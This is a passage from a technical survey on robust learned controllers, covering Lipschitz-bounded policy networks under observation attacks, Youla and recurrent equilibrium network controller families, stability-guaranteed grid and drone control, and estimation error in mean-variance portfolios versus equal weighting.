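| Cayley | 13.6 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 |
| Sandwich | 17.5 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.6 | 20.2 |

As the bound tightened, the performance of Sandwich networks began to fall between L = 20 and L = 10. Some of the drop at L = 5 may be due to unfinished training. Networks with spectral normalization lost the game at L = 20 and below.

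Barbara and colleagues then measured how much an attacker had to change the images, in total Euclidean distance, to make each policy lose:

| Layer type | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 60 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | – | – | – | 9.8 | 21.3 |
| AOL | – | – | – | 19.2 | 42.3 |
| Cayley | 106 | 154 | 129 | 67 | 54 |
| Sandwich | 183 | over 200 | 99 | 58 | 43 |

The unconstrained network lost at 19.5. A Sandwich network with L = 20 therefore withstood an attack five times larger and played equally well without one. One with L = 10 withstood an attack more than ten times larger but gave up 0.6 points. Sandwich networks with L = 10 also tolerated nearly twice as much random noise as the unconstrained network.

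Low sensitivity was not enough to produce a robust policy. At L = 100, a search for the most damaging input changes found a sensitivity of about 42 in both the spectrally normalized and Sandwich networks, but the Sandwich network played better and withstood an attack twice as large. The spectrally normalized network at L = 60 did worse under attack than a network with no bound, partly because it barely won even on clean images.

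These attack sizes may overstate how robust the policies are. Barbara and colleagues could not directly calculate how a change in the image would affect the score, so their attacks tried to change the network's output as much as possible. An attack aimed at lowering the score could succeed with a smaller change to the image. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that earlier methods for smoothing policies were not robust enough against stronger attacks.

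### Robots and policies with memory

Robot developers often limit a policy's sensitivity to stop jitter, which noisy measurements can cause even without an adversary. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) uses a training penalty instead of a built-in bound, partly because built-in bounds can slow the computation of each action. A four-legged robot trained this way in simulation walked more smoothly, used less energy and coped with sudden changes in its target speed. Not every built-in bound slows this computation, since a Sandwich network can be converted into an ordinary network after training.

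A suitable L depends on the task. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) measured the sensitivity of robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations. The values were 0.2 to 1.3 for pushing a T-shaped block and 11 to 15 for kitchen tasks. These policies had no imposed limit, so they may have been more sensitive than the tasks required. Still, a bound that leaves the block-pushing policies unchanged could rule out every kitchen policy in the comparison. For imitation policies with a bound, *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) derives a limit on the performance lost to small observation attacks.

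Policies with memory need a bound on their response to a whole sequence of inputs, because one false reading can affect many later actions. *R2DN* (2025) obtains such a bound by applying the small-gain theorem inside the policy. It connects a network whose sensitivity is at most 1 to a linear memory whose gain from the network's output back to its input is below 1. Two copies of the policy that start with different memories then converge when they receive the same inputs. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses a related type of network to fly drones. Guaranteeing that the closed loop is stable requires further restrictions on the policy.

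### Pruning a policy network

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, bound the worst-case loss from an observation attack of size ε by

α · c · L̃ · ε,

where α depends on the rewards and discount factor, and c on how random the policy's actions are. L̃ is an upper bound on the network's sensitivity. It multiplies one number per layer, such as the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights. Setting a weight to zero can never increase such a number, so pruning can never increase the bound.

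Pruning can still raise the network's actual sensitivity while lowering L̃. Suppose two hidden units both compute max(0, x), and the output subtracts one from the other, so it is always zero. Pruning the negative output weight changes the output to max(0, x), which raises the actual sensitivity from 0 to 1 while L̃ falls from 2 to 1.41. The theorem also applies only while the remaining weights stay fixed, and further training can increase them.

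The bound is too loose to guarantee much in the experiments. With their discount factor of 0.99 and action noise of 0.1, α · c is about 79,000 times the largest possible reward per step, while total rewards can never differ by more than 200 times that reward. For the attack size used on the hopper, 0.075, the bound is below that limit only if L̃ is below about 0.034, and such a policy would hardly react to the robot's movements. Andam and colleagues found an error in α, which comes from earlier work, but correcting it raises the bound by only 1% here.

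Pedley and colleagues also pruned policies during training and measured their scores under four kinds of attack. The table compares two ways of choosing which weights to remove. A value of 1 is the score of an unpruned policy trained with the same penalty on sensitivity:

| Task | Weights removed | Share removed | Score without attack | Average score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Smallest | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
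| Hopper | Random | 90% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Walker2d | Smallest | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Walker2d | Random | 30% | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| HalfCheetah | Smallest | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 85% | 0.90 | 1.35 |

These gains are probably too high, because Pedley and colleagues chose each share by its results on the same tests. The best share is also uncertain. They say the walker's robustness collapses beyond 50% pruning, but the best share in the table is 70% when the smallest weights are removed. Results also varied between training runs. In 7 of 12 combinations of task and pruning method, the weakest of five runs did worse under attack than the unpruned policy. The experiments suggest that pruning often helps, but they do not support the guarantee in the paper's title.

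### Whether robustness conflicts with performance

In the pendulum task, a tight enough bound excluded the best policy. Researchers disagree about whether robustness to observation attacks must reduce performance in general, a dispute that Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) recount in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues showed that there may be no single policy that is most robust from every starting state, which suggested that robustness and performance conflict. In 2024, Li and co-authors proved that such a policy exists, and also performs best without attacks, if no allowed attack moves the observation to a state where a different action would be best.

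That condition is important but does not always hold. If a thermostat should turn the heating off at exactly 20 degrees and an attacker can shift the reading by half a degree, the condition fails at 20.2 degrees because the attacker can make the room appear to still need heat. With continuous actions, the best action usually changes slightly with every change in the state, so the condition can hold only approximately.

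Li and colleagues argue that the practical conflict comes largely from training. They compared ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker they could compute. They also tested a method called BARPO, in which the attacker instead tries to change the policy's actions as much as possible, and training also rewards performance without an attack. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the lowest average score under six attacks:

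| Task | Ordinary training | Strongest attacker | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker made the policies more robust, but cut their scores without an attack by 32 to 72%. Li and colleagues explain that training gets stuck because such an attacker leaves many poor policies that no small change can improve. BARPO's policies scored higher both with and without an attack in every task. Much of the performance lost by training against the strongest attacker was therefore avoidable, although the worst attack still cut the scores of BARPO's policies by 34 to 64%.

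Andam and colleagues tried to limit the worst-case loss directly by adjusting the weight on robustness during training. On HalfCheetah, one such policy scored 5,903 without an attack, the highest of the eight methods they tested, and still scored 3,728 under the worst attack. On Hopper, the most robust policy scored 2,617 without an attack and 1,487 under the worst attack, while the policy that did best without an attack scored 3,555 without one and 1,129 under the worst. Demanding more robustness could also make a policy less robust. When they lowered the allowed loss on HalfCheetah from 20% to 10%, one method's score under attack fell from 4,680 to 888.

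Better training or a more flexible network can improve both robustness and performance, as long as the sensitivity bound is not so tight that it excludes good policies. The evidence therefore does not show a fixed tradeoff between the two.

### Input scaling, abrupt actions and wrong rewards

A Lipschitz bound has no meaning until the designer chooses units for the inputs. A heating rule with a sensitivity of 0.1 per degree Celsius has a sensitivity of 0.056 per degree Fahrenheit, so the same numerical bound allows different rules in each unit. Developers often divide each input by its standard deviation in the training data. If a temperature had a standard deviation of only 0.1 degrees during training, a half-degree sensor error becomes a change of five units.

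A single bound also treats all inputs alike, even if one sensor is much easier to attack or the robot needs to react strongly to another. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier methods for humanoids typically used one bound for all input directions, mainly to reduce oscillation. The protection also depends on how the size of an attack is measured. Changing every pixel of a 10,000-pixel image by 1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 100, so a Euclidean bound that protects well against changes to a few pixels may guarantee little against a faint change to the whole image.

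Some tasks need a strong or abrupt response. If the room in the earlier example drifted away from its target on its own, with x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + 0.5u_t, no policy with L below 0.2 could bring it back, because the policy's response would always be weaker than the drift. An emergency brake has to go from no force to full force over a small change in measured distance. A designer can leave such a response to a separate safety system, but then has to protect that system's sensors too.

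Low sensitivity does not protect against a wrong reward. A policy that ignores its inputs and always does the same thing satisfies every Lipschitz bound. One example is always keeping the hotel valve shut, which the faulty energy bonus would have rewarded.

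## Controller families in which every member is stable

A tight sensitivity bound can exclude every controller that would stabilize an unstable system, while a loose one guarantees little. A designer can instead define the family by closed-loop behavior, so that every parameter value gives a stable loop. As long as the assumptions behind that guarantee hold, a wrong reward, a small dataset or stopping training early can make the controller perform poorly but cannot make the loop unstable.

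### The Youla parameterization

Consider a system with one state,

x′ = ax + u + w,

where x′ is the next state, u the command and w an unknown disturbance. With a = 1.2, the state grows by 20% per step without control. A base controller u = −Kx with K = 0.9 stabilizes it, because each step then shrinks the state to a − K = 0.3 times its previous size.

Suppose the designer wants to add a learned correction. If a network reads x directly, its output changes x, and the changed x goes back into the network. This feedback can destabilize the loop even if the network is stable by itself. The Youla parameterization, which Youla and co-authors and, independently, Kučera developed for linear systems in the 1970s, avoids the problem. The controller predicts each new state and computes the surprise,

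s = x′ − (ax + u),

which is the part of the motion that its model did not predict. The correction Q reads only the surprises so far, and the command becomes

u = −Kx + Q(s).

If the model is correct, s equals w. The controller cannot influence w, so no feedback passes through Q. A stable Q turns bounded disturbances into a bounded correction, and the base controller keeps the state bounded under that correction. Q can therefore be any stable system, including a large neural network. In this example, multiplying the latest surprise by −0.3 is enough to limit the effect of each disturbance to a single step.

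This restriction excludes no useful linear controller, because every linear controller that stabilizes a linear system has this form for some stable Q. *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) proves a similar result for nonlinear systems that are already stable or have a stabilizing base controller. If the controller measures the whole state and has an exact model, this form includes exactly the controllers that preserve stability. In principle, the restriction then loses no performance, although any actual network for Q can represent only some of these controllers.

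In *Generative design of stabilizing controllers with diffusion models*, Cercola, Materassi and Formentin (2025) trained a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images, to produce a linear Q for a given system and performance targets. The resulting controller may miss the targets, but it is stable if the description of the system is right.

### How model error limits the correction

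Now suppose that the true system multiplies the state by a + Δ, while the controller's model still uses a. The surprise becomes

s = Δx + w.

It now depends on the state, so Q is part of a feedback loop again. Let ‖x‖, ‖s‖ and ‖w‖ be the largest values that these quantities reach over time, and let ‖Q‖ be the gain of Q. If the system starts at rest, then

‖x‖ ≤ |a − K| · ‖x‖ + (1 + ‖Q‖) · ‖s‖,
‖s‖ ≤ |Δ| · ‖x‖ + ‖w‖.

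By the small-gain condition, the loop is stable if

|Δ|(1 + ‖Q‖) / (1 − |a − K|) < 1.

With a = 1.2, K = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, this becomes 0.1(1 + ‖Q‖)/0.7 < 1, so the gain of Q must stay below 6. The limit falls quickly as the model gets worse:

| Model error Δ | Gain of Q must stay below |
|---|---|
| 0 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.7 | no gain is safe |

At Δ = 0.7, the base controller fails even without Q, since a + Δ − K = 1. The limit at Δ = 0.1 is exact, because a Q that multiplies the latest surprise by 6 puts the loop on the edge of instability. A Q that multiplies it by −9 keeps the loop stable, but the condition still excludes this Q because it does not take the sign into account.

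With the same model error, a network that reads x directly would need a gain below 0.6 for a comparable guarantee. The Youla form allows a gain ten times as large because the model has already removed most of the predictable motion from Q's input. Furieri and colleagues show that the same tradeoff holds for nonlinear systems. If the model error has a finite gain, a small enough bound on Q preserves stability, but the designer needs to know how large the error can be to set that bound. As the error approaches zero, the family grows to include all stability-preserving controllers.

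### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Q usually needs memory, because a good response to a disturbance can last many steps. Training must be able to change the parameters of that memory freely without making it unstable. In the simplest case, a memory

q′ = tanh(θ) · q + s

gradually forgets old surprises whatever θ is, because tanh(θ) always lies between −1 and 1.

Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs) extend this idea to large nonlinear networks. At each step, a REN with memory q solves

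z = σ(C₁q + D₁₁z + D₁₂s + b)

for the values z of its hidden units, then computes its output and next memory as weighted sums of q, z and s. The name comes from z appearing on both sides of the equation. Like Sandwich layers, RENs have a direct parameterization: a formula converts any list of real numbers into weights that make the network contracting, meaning that two copies with different memories converge exponentially when they receive the same inputs. The designer can also set a Lipschitz bound.

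*Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) uses a REN as the correction Q. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear systems with incomplete measurements and unknown disturbances. The extension requires an existing base controller that makes the closed loop contracting, and an observer that estimates the state from measurements. The observer must converge, and it must reproduce the system exactly when there are no disturbances.

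Under these assumptions, every Youla-REN policy makes the closed loop contracting if the system is linear or the controller measures its whole state. If the system is nonlinear and the measurements are incomplete, unknown disturbances can prevent contraction. In the paper's counterexample, a system under a constant disturbance settles into different motions depending on where it starts. The motions stay bounded, within a distance proportional to the disturbance. The observer in this example ignores its measurements, although they reveal the state exactly. An observer that predicted each state from the latest measurement would restore contraction.

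### Tests of Youla-REN policies

Barbara and colleagues first tested a reward that penalized only control effort, with a large extra penalty above a threshold. The highest-scoring policy was therefore to do nothing and let the system become unstable. The Youla-REN policies used much less effort than the base controller but stayed stable, because the family excludes the do-nothing policy that this faulty reward favored.

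Another test compared Youla-RENs with RENs that read the measurements directly, using Doyle's example of an optimal controller with almost no margin for error. Both were trained on 100-second simulations. The Youla-RENs approached the optimal cost smoothly from all ten random starts. The direct RENs never came close, and some that appeared stable for 100 seconds became unstable in longer simulations, so their training scores were too optimistic.

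However, the guarantee in this test assumed an exact model, and a policy close to Doyle's optimum is probably as fragile as the optimal controller.

The last test, which included model error, was to balance a pole on a cart when the pole's mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. Barbara and colleagues bounded the gain of the REN to cover this range, allowing strong reactions only to fast changes. The policy stayed stable at every mass and performed about as well as a fixed linear controller designed for the true mass. An LSTM, a common type of network with memory, did well over most of the range when added to the same base controller, but it became unstable with light poles. Networks without a base controller often failed to stabilize the pole. A few LSTMs performed similarly after much longer training, but the best one also became unstable in long runs.

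They also obtained a similar stability guarantee for a REN that read the measurements directly, but its permitted gain was more than 200 times smaller than with the Youla form, and the policy performed much worse. The Youla form therefore helped mainly by leaving the policy more freedom under the same guarantee.

*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* adds a REN to a conventional drone controller. The table compares it in simulation with the conventional controller alone and with a predictive controller that plans ahead. Each cell gives the average position error over 30 routes, excluding crashes, and the share of flights that crashed:

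| Change from the model | Conventional | Predictive | Conventional + REN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% heavier | 0.89 m, 7% | 0.78 m, 10% | 0.62 m, 0% |
| 30% lighter | 0.71 m, 3% | 0.73 m, 3% | 0.59 m, 0% |
| 50% more drag | 0.74 m, 7% | 0.73 m, 0% | 0.67 m, 0% |
| Motors 30% slower to respond | 0.49 m, 0% | 0.42 m, 0% | 0.44 m, 0% |
| Steady push of 15 newtons | 0.65 m, 7% | 0.71 m, 27% | 0.34 m, 3% |

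The REN's training included random pushes of up to 20 newtons, so its good result in the last row may be due as much to training as to structure. Its training did not include changes in mass, so the results with changed mass are better evidence for the structure. The predictive controller was more accurate on two of three routes that exceeded the drone's physical limits. In strong wind, a real drone stayed closer to its route with the REN than with either of the other controllers.

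### Projecting commands onto a stabilizing set

Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies*, let a network output any command and then correct it if necessary. They use a Lyapunov function V, which measures distance from the target and is zero only there. The system is stable if V always shrinks fast enough. For each state, they calculate which commands make V shrink fast enough under the worst allowed disturbance. If the network's command is not one of these, they replace it with the nearest one that is.

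For example, suppose that

dx/dt = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.5|x|,

and take V = x². The worst disturbance makes V change at the rate 3x² + 2xu. If the designer requires V to shrink at a rate of at least V, the command must satisfy xu ≤ −2x². At x = 1, the projection therefore leaves a proposed command of −5 alone but changes −1 to −2.

Donti and colleagues take V from a robust linear controller designed for the same disturbances. That controller's own command always qualifies, so the set is never empty. The table compares the average loss without an attack and under a disturbance computed to harm that particular controller. Lower is better, and all three network columns used reinforcement learning:

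| Task | Unrestricted network | Adversarial training | Robust linear rule | Network with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random system 1 | 21 / unstable | 27 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
| Random system 2 | 82 / unstable | 147 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Cart-pole | 7.2 / 172.1 | 8.3 / 41.2 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | 7.7 / 137.6 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
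| Microgrid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

The projected network stayed stable in every task and always beat the robust linear rule when there was no attack. Under attack, it did better than the linear rule in three tasks and worse in two. In the microgrid, its loss was nine times the linear rule's and four times that of adversarial training, which offers no guarantee. The projection makes V shrink, but V is not the loss, so a stable system can still have a high loss.

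The allowed disturbances in these tests shrink to zero as the state and command approach zero. Such bounds suit modeling errors better than a steady wind, which still pushes on the system when it is at its target.

A hard limit can also interfere with learning. Training usually adds small random changes to each command. If the command is at the limit of −2, the projection cancels every change that would cross it, so the policy learns from a biased sample. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) calculates corrections for this bias. Its policy is a robust predictive controller whose model, costs and constraints have adjustable parameters. The controller chooses only commands that keep the system within safety limits under all the disturbances it accounts for.

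### Controllers that push against the deviation

Some physical systems allow a simpler stability guarantee that does not require a precise model. When a power grid loses generation or gains load, its frequency falls. Batteries and solar plants can respond through inverters, the electronics that connect them to the grid. Operators usually program a linear response, called droop control, but an inverter can follow almost any curve.

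For a single machine with frequency deviation ω, inertia M and damping D,

M · dω/dt = −Dω − u(ω).

The energy of the deviation, ½Mω², changes at the rate −Dω² − ω · u(ω). If u always has the same sign as ω, the controller can only remove energy, whatever the values of M and D.

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) extends this argument to a network of machines. It proves that the grid's equilibrium is locally stable if every controller's response increases with its local frequency deviation and the phase angles of connected points differ by less than 90 degrees. The proof does not depend on the grid's layout or parameters, but it assumes lossless lines and constant voltages. The paper also says the grid recovers from any starting point within the 90-degree region. However, its argument shows only that energy falls while the grid stays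 in that region, and a large enough frequency difference could push the grid outside it.

Each controller is a small neural network whose output, plotted against its input, is a line with many segments. The slope of each segment is a separate non-negative parameter, so the line never falls. In simulations of a 39-bus model of the New England grid, these controllers averaged 11% lower loss than the best linear droop control. An unrestricted network also appeared to train successfully, but it produced large, unstable oscillations in use. Training had covered only two seconds of simulated time from a limited number of starting points.

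*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) applies an increasing function to an accumulated error, which helps return the frequency to its normal value. In *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees* (2023), Cui, Jiang and colleagues generalize the PI controller in a similar way, replacing both of its constant gains with strictly monotone neural networks. A function of several variables is strictly monotone if any change in input has a positive inner product with the resulting change in output. The gradient of a strictly convex function has this property, so they use the gradients of convex networks.

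The guarantee requires the system to be passive, which roughly means that it cannot release more energy than it has received. Many models of vehicle groups, power grids and communication networks are passive. For such systems, the controller brings the output to its target with no lasting error, and one proof covers a range of targets. In vehicle and power-grid simulations, it reduced the penalty incurred in reaching the target by at least 30% compared with the best linear controller, while unstructured neural networks became unstable.

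These guarantees allow arbitrarily steep responses because they assume the controller acts continuously. Suppose the inverter in the one-machine example holds each command for h seconds and there is no damping. If the slope of its response exceeds 2M/h, each correction overshoots and leaves a larger deviation than before, so the oscillation grows. A designer therefore has to restrict the size of the slope as well as its sign.

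### Learning from disturbances during operation

The controllers above finish training before they go into use. A disturbance-response controller keeps adjusting while an adversary disturbs the system. In the basic version, called disturbance-action control, the controller knows the linear dynamics, so it can calculate past disturbances from the states it has measured. It then applies

u_t = −Kx_t + M₁w_{t−1} + … + M_H w_{t−H}.

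This is the Youla form with a linear Q that depends only on the last H disturbances. For fixed weights M₁ to M_H, bounded disturbances produce a bounded correction.

This form also makes learning easier because the state depends linearly on the weights M. A convex cost therefore remains convex in M, and gradient descent can approach the best weights. If the controller adjusted K instead, the effect of a disturbance i steps later would depend on (a − K)^i, and the cost could be non-convex.

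*Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues, 2019) proves that the controller's regret grows roughly as √T over T steps, so the average excess cost per step approaches zero. Regret is the controller's total cost minus the total cost of the best policy in a comparison class, chosen with full knowledge of the disturbances. The costs can be any convex functions, and the disturbances need not follow a probability distribution. *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification* (2020) says the key to this result was choosing disturbance-action control as the policy class.

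*Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) reduces the growth of regret over T steps from √T to log T when the costs are known quadratic functions. Ignoring constants, regret after a million steps is then about 14 instead of 1,000. In *Adaptive Gradient Online Control* (2021), Muthirayan, Yuan and Khargonekar obtain rates between √T and log T, depending on how strongly the costs curve.

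Changing a controller during operation could cause instability. *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) uses updates that ensure every new controller is stabilizing if the first one was. Its simulations of a chemical plant include an attack that cancels the controller's commands.

An opponent may still be able to exploit a controller with low regret. Regret evaluates the comparison policy on the same disturbances the controller faced, but an opponent who reacts to the policy might have chosen different ones against the comparison policy. The comparison class may also contain no good policy. A designer can look for weaknesses with the method in *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification*, which learns disturbances that maximize a given controller's cost.

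### Bad policies that are stable

A stable family can contain controllers with very different performance. In the scalar example with Δ = 0.1, a constant disturbance of 1 eventually moves the state by 1.67 under the base controller. Adding a Q that multiplies the latest surprise by −0.3 reduces this to 1.11, and multiplying by +5 instead increases it to 60, even though all three controllers are stable. Because stability doesn't guarantee good performance, *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) combines a stable family with a statistical bound on the cost under new disturbances.

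Neither guarantee corrects the objective. In the test of Youla-RENs, the reward for low control effort did no harm only because doing nothing was unstable. Keeping the hotel valve shut is stable, so a family of stable controllers would not exclude it.

Physical limits can also invalidate a guarantee. If the actuator in the scalar example cannot push harder than 1, no controller can bring the state back once it exceeds 5, because the state then grows by more than 1 per step on its own. In the 15-newton test, the drone faced a push of about twice its own weight, and even with the REN it crashed in one of 30 flights.

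For many nonlinear systems, a designer can find a controller that works near the target but not one that works from every state. Earlier parameterizations generally required a system that was stable without control, a base controller that stabilized it from every state, or an observer that always converged. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (2026) instead describes all controllers that return the system to the target exponentially fast from nearby states as a combination of linear feedback and a learned nonlinear correction. The designer then has to determine how large that region is and keep the system inside it.

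## Portfolio rules fitted to noisy returns

A small investor's trades barely move prices, so a portfolio rule usually has no feedback loop to stabilize. Estimation error is the larger danger. Returns are so noisy that even decades of data are little help in predicting which asset will do best, and an optimizer fitted to that data favors assets that happened to do well.

### How mean-variance choice magnifies errors

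Mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, balances expected return against variance. Let μ list the assets' expected returns above the risk-free rate, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the returns. The portfolio weights w maximize

wᵀμ − (γ/2) · wᵀΣw, which gives w = Σ⁻¹μ/γ,

where γ is the investor's aversion to risk. Dividing the weights by their sum gives the portfolio of risky assets alone. If μ and Σ are correct, no other portfolio has a higher Sharpe ratio. In practice, investors replace them with estimates from past returns.

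DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an example with two assets. Both have a true expected return of 8% a year and a volatility (standard deviation) of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. Now suppose that the estimate for the first asset is 9%. The weights are then proportional to

9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91.

Dividing by their sum, 0.17, puts 635% of the investor's wealth in the first asset and −535% in the second. The negative weight represents a short sale, in which the investor borrows the second asset and sells it.

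The optimizer predicts a return of 14.4% for this portfolio. Its true return is still 8%, and its volatility is 26%, so its true Sharpe ratio is 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the equal split. Such an error would not be unusual, because even after ten years of data, the standard error of the difference between the two average returns is about 0.9 percentage points.

The positions are extreme because the assets are nearly identical, so buying one and selling the other appears to earn a profit at almost no risk. If their correlation were 0.5, the same error would give weights of 59% and 41%.

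### Fourteen models against equal weighting

Equal weighting, or the 1/N rule, puts the same share of wealth in each of N assets and requires no estimates. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared it with 14 optimizing models on seven datasets of monthly returns. The datasets covered US sectors and industries, national stock markets, and portfolios of US stocks grouped by size and value. Most of the models were designed to reduce estimation error. Some pulled the estimated returns toward a common value, some ignored expected returns and minimized variance, and others banned short sales or combined several portfolios.

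In the main tests, each model chose weights using data from the previous 120 months, held them for one month, then moved the window forward and repeated the process. None of the 14 models consistently beat equal weighting on Sharpe ratio, turnover, or certainty equivalent, which is the risk-free return an investor would value as highly as the portfolio.

The 2006 draft shows how much estimation error can reduce performance. On the US sectors, plain mean-variance optimization had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when fitted and tested on the same data. On new months it had 0.08, while equal weighting had 0.19. On the national markets, its ratio fell from 0.21 to −0.07, while equal weighting had 0.13. In the industry data, individual weights ranged from about −3.8 million percent to almost +1 million percent. Dividing by the sum of the weights can produce such numbers when long and short positions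 nearly cancel.

Ignoring expected returns made the weights much less extreme. On the national markets, the minimum-variance portfolio's weight on the world index stayed between −140% and 124%. Minimizing variance without short sales gave the best Sharpe ratios overall, but the difference from equal weighting was rarely statistically significant.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much history mean-variance optimization would need before it could be expected to beat equal weighting. With parameters based on the US stock market, it would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months for 50. Errors in estimating expected returns accounted for much more of this requirement than errors in estimating covariances. The method needs less history when there are few assets, or when the best portfolio is much better than the equally weighted one.

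### Objections and later tests

Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, argue that this result arises largely because the research design focused on portfolios with high estimation risk. They propose simple active rules that beat equal weighting. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) also favors a middle course, in which rules use each asset's volatility but ignore correlations. For example, an investor can weight each asset in proportion to the inverse of its variance, which never produces a short position.

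Collins reviews other objections in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*. Kritzman and co-authors blamed the short estimation windows. Zakamulin raised a problem for the defenders of optimization. Low-volatility stocks in widely used US datasets had earned unusually good returns for their risk, so a rule that minimizes variance would benefit even if its optimization added nothing else.

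Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for six datasets. All results on new data are after trading costs:

| Dataset (number of assets) | Equal weights | Mean-variance, same data | Mean-variance, new data | Mean-variance, no short sales | Minimum variance, no short sales |
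|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors (11) | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| US industries (11) | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| National markets (9) | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Market, size and value portfolios (3) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Stocks grouped by size and value (21) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| The same with extra factors (24) | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

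No rule beat equal weighting on every dataset, but more rules beat it on some datasets than in the original study. Gelmini and Uberti attribute this to more volatile markets. Plain optimization did best on the last dataset, where its Sharpe ratio was more than twice that of equal weighting. But its certainty equivalent there was 0.34% a month, compared with 0.80% for equal weighting. On the industry dataset, its certainty equivalent was −142% a month. Whether a rule beats equal weighting can therefore depend on the measure as well as the data.

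Six datasets are also too few to rule out luck. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li tested 13 rules that researchers had reported as better than equal weighting. Each rule was significantly better in at most 10% of 6,000 datasets of randomly sampled stocks. In *Sector-Level Out-of-Sample Performance of the Naive and Sharpe Portfolios*, Haley (2025) drew 1,100 datasets from the sectors of the S&P 500 and split the data at April 2020. Equal weighting had significantly better Sharpe ratios than the optimized portfolio in ten of 11 sectors. But all 1,100 datasets share the same recovery from the pandemic crash, so they amount to far fewer than 1,100 independent tests.

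Equal weighting may do well partly because the restriction sacrifices little performance. In *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, Yuan and Zhou (2023) prove that equal weighting approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows, if a single common factor drives returns and the remaining risks can be diversified away. They also find that with few assets, mixing equal weights with an estimated portfolio can do better than equal weighting alone. With many assets, mixing in portfolios based on known return patterns or machine learning can help, but only if those portfolios are themselves profitable.

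### Short-sale bans and exposure limits

An investor who is barred from short sales can still choose any portfolio with non-negative weights. Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, explain why the ban can reduce risk even when the best portfolio includes short positions.

Let S be the estimated covariance matrix, and suppose that the investor minimizes estimated variance under the ban. Every asset in the resulting portfolio has the same covariance, c, with the portfolio as a whole. An excluded asset i typically has a higher covariance, c + λᵢ, so selling it short would reduce the estimated risk. For the assets held, λᵢ = 0. The restricted portfolio is then exactly the one that an investor without the ban would choose using the altered matrix

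S̃ᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ − λᵢ − λⱼ.

The ban therefore works like shrinkage, a statistical method that pulls extreme estimates toward more typical values. It lowers the estimated covariances of the assets that the optimizer would otherwise sell most heavily. These estimates are unusually high, and so are more likely than others to be too high. Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang's *A Note on "Risk reduction in large portfolios"* later corrected the proof of another proposition in the paper, but this equivalence still holds.

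Suppose two assets have volatilities of 20% and 30% and an estimated correlation of 0.9. Without a ban on short selling, the minimum-variance portfolio holds 164% of the first and −64% of the second, with an estimated volatility of 17.6%. With the ban, it holds only the first asset and has a volatility of 20%. The ban has the same effect as lowering the second asset's volatility to 24.9% and the correlation to 0.80.

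If the true correlation is 0.9, the ban on short positions raises volatility by 2.4 percentage points. If it is 0.6, the ban prevents the 26% volatility that the portfolio would have with the short position. In this example, the ban reduces risk whenever the true correlation is below about 0.83.

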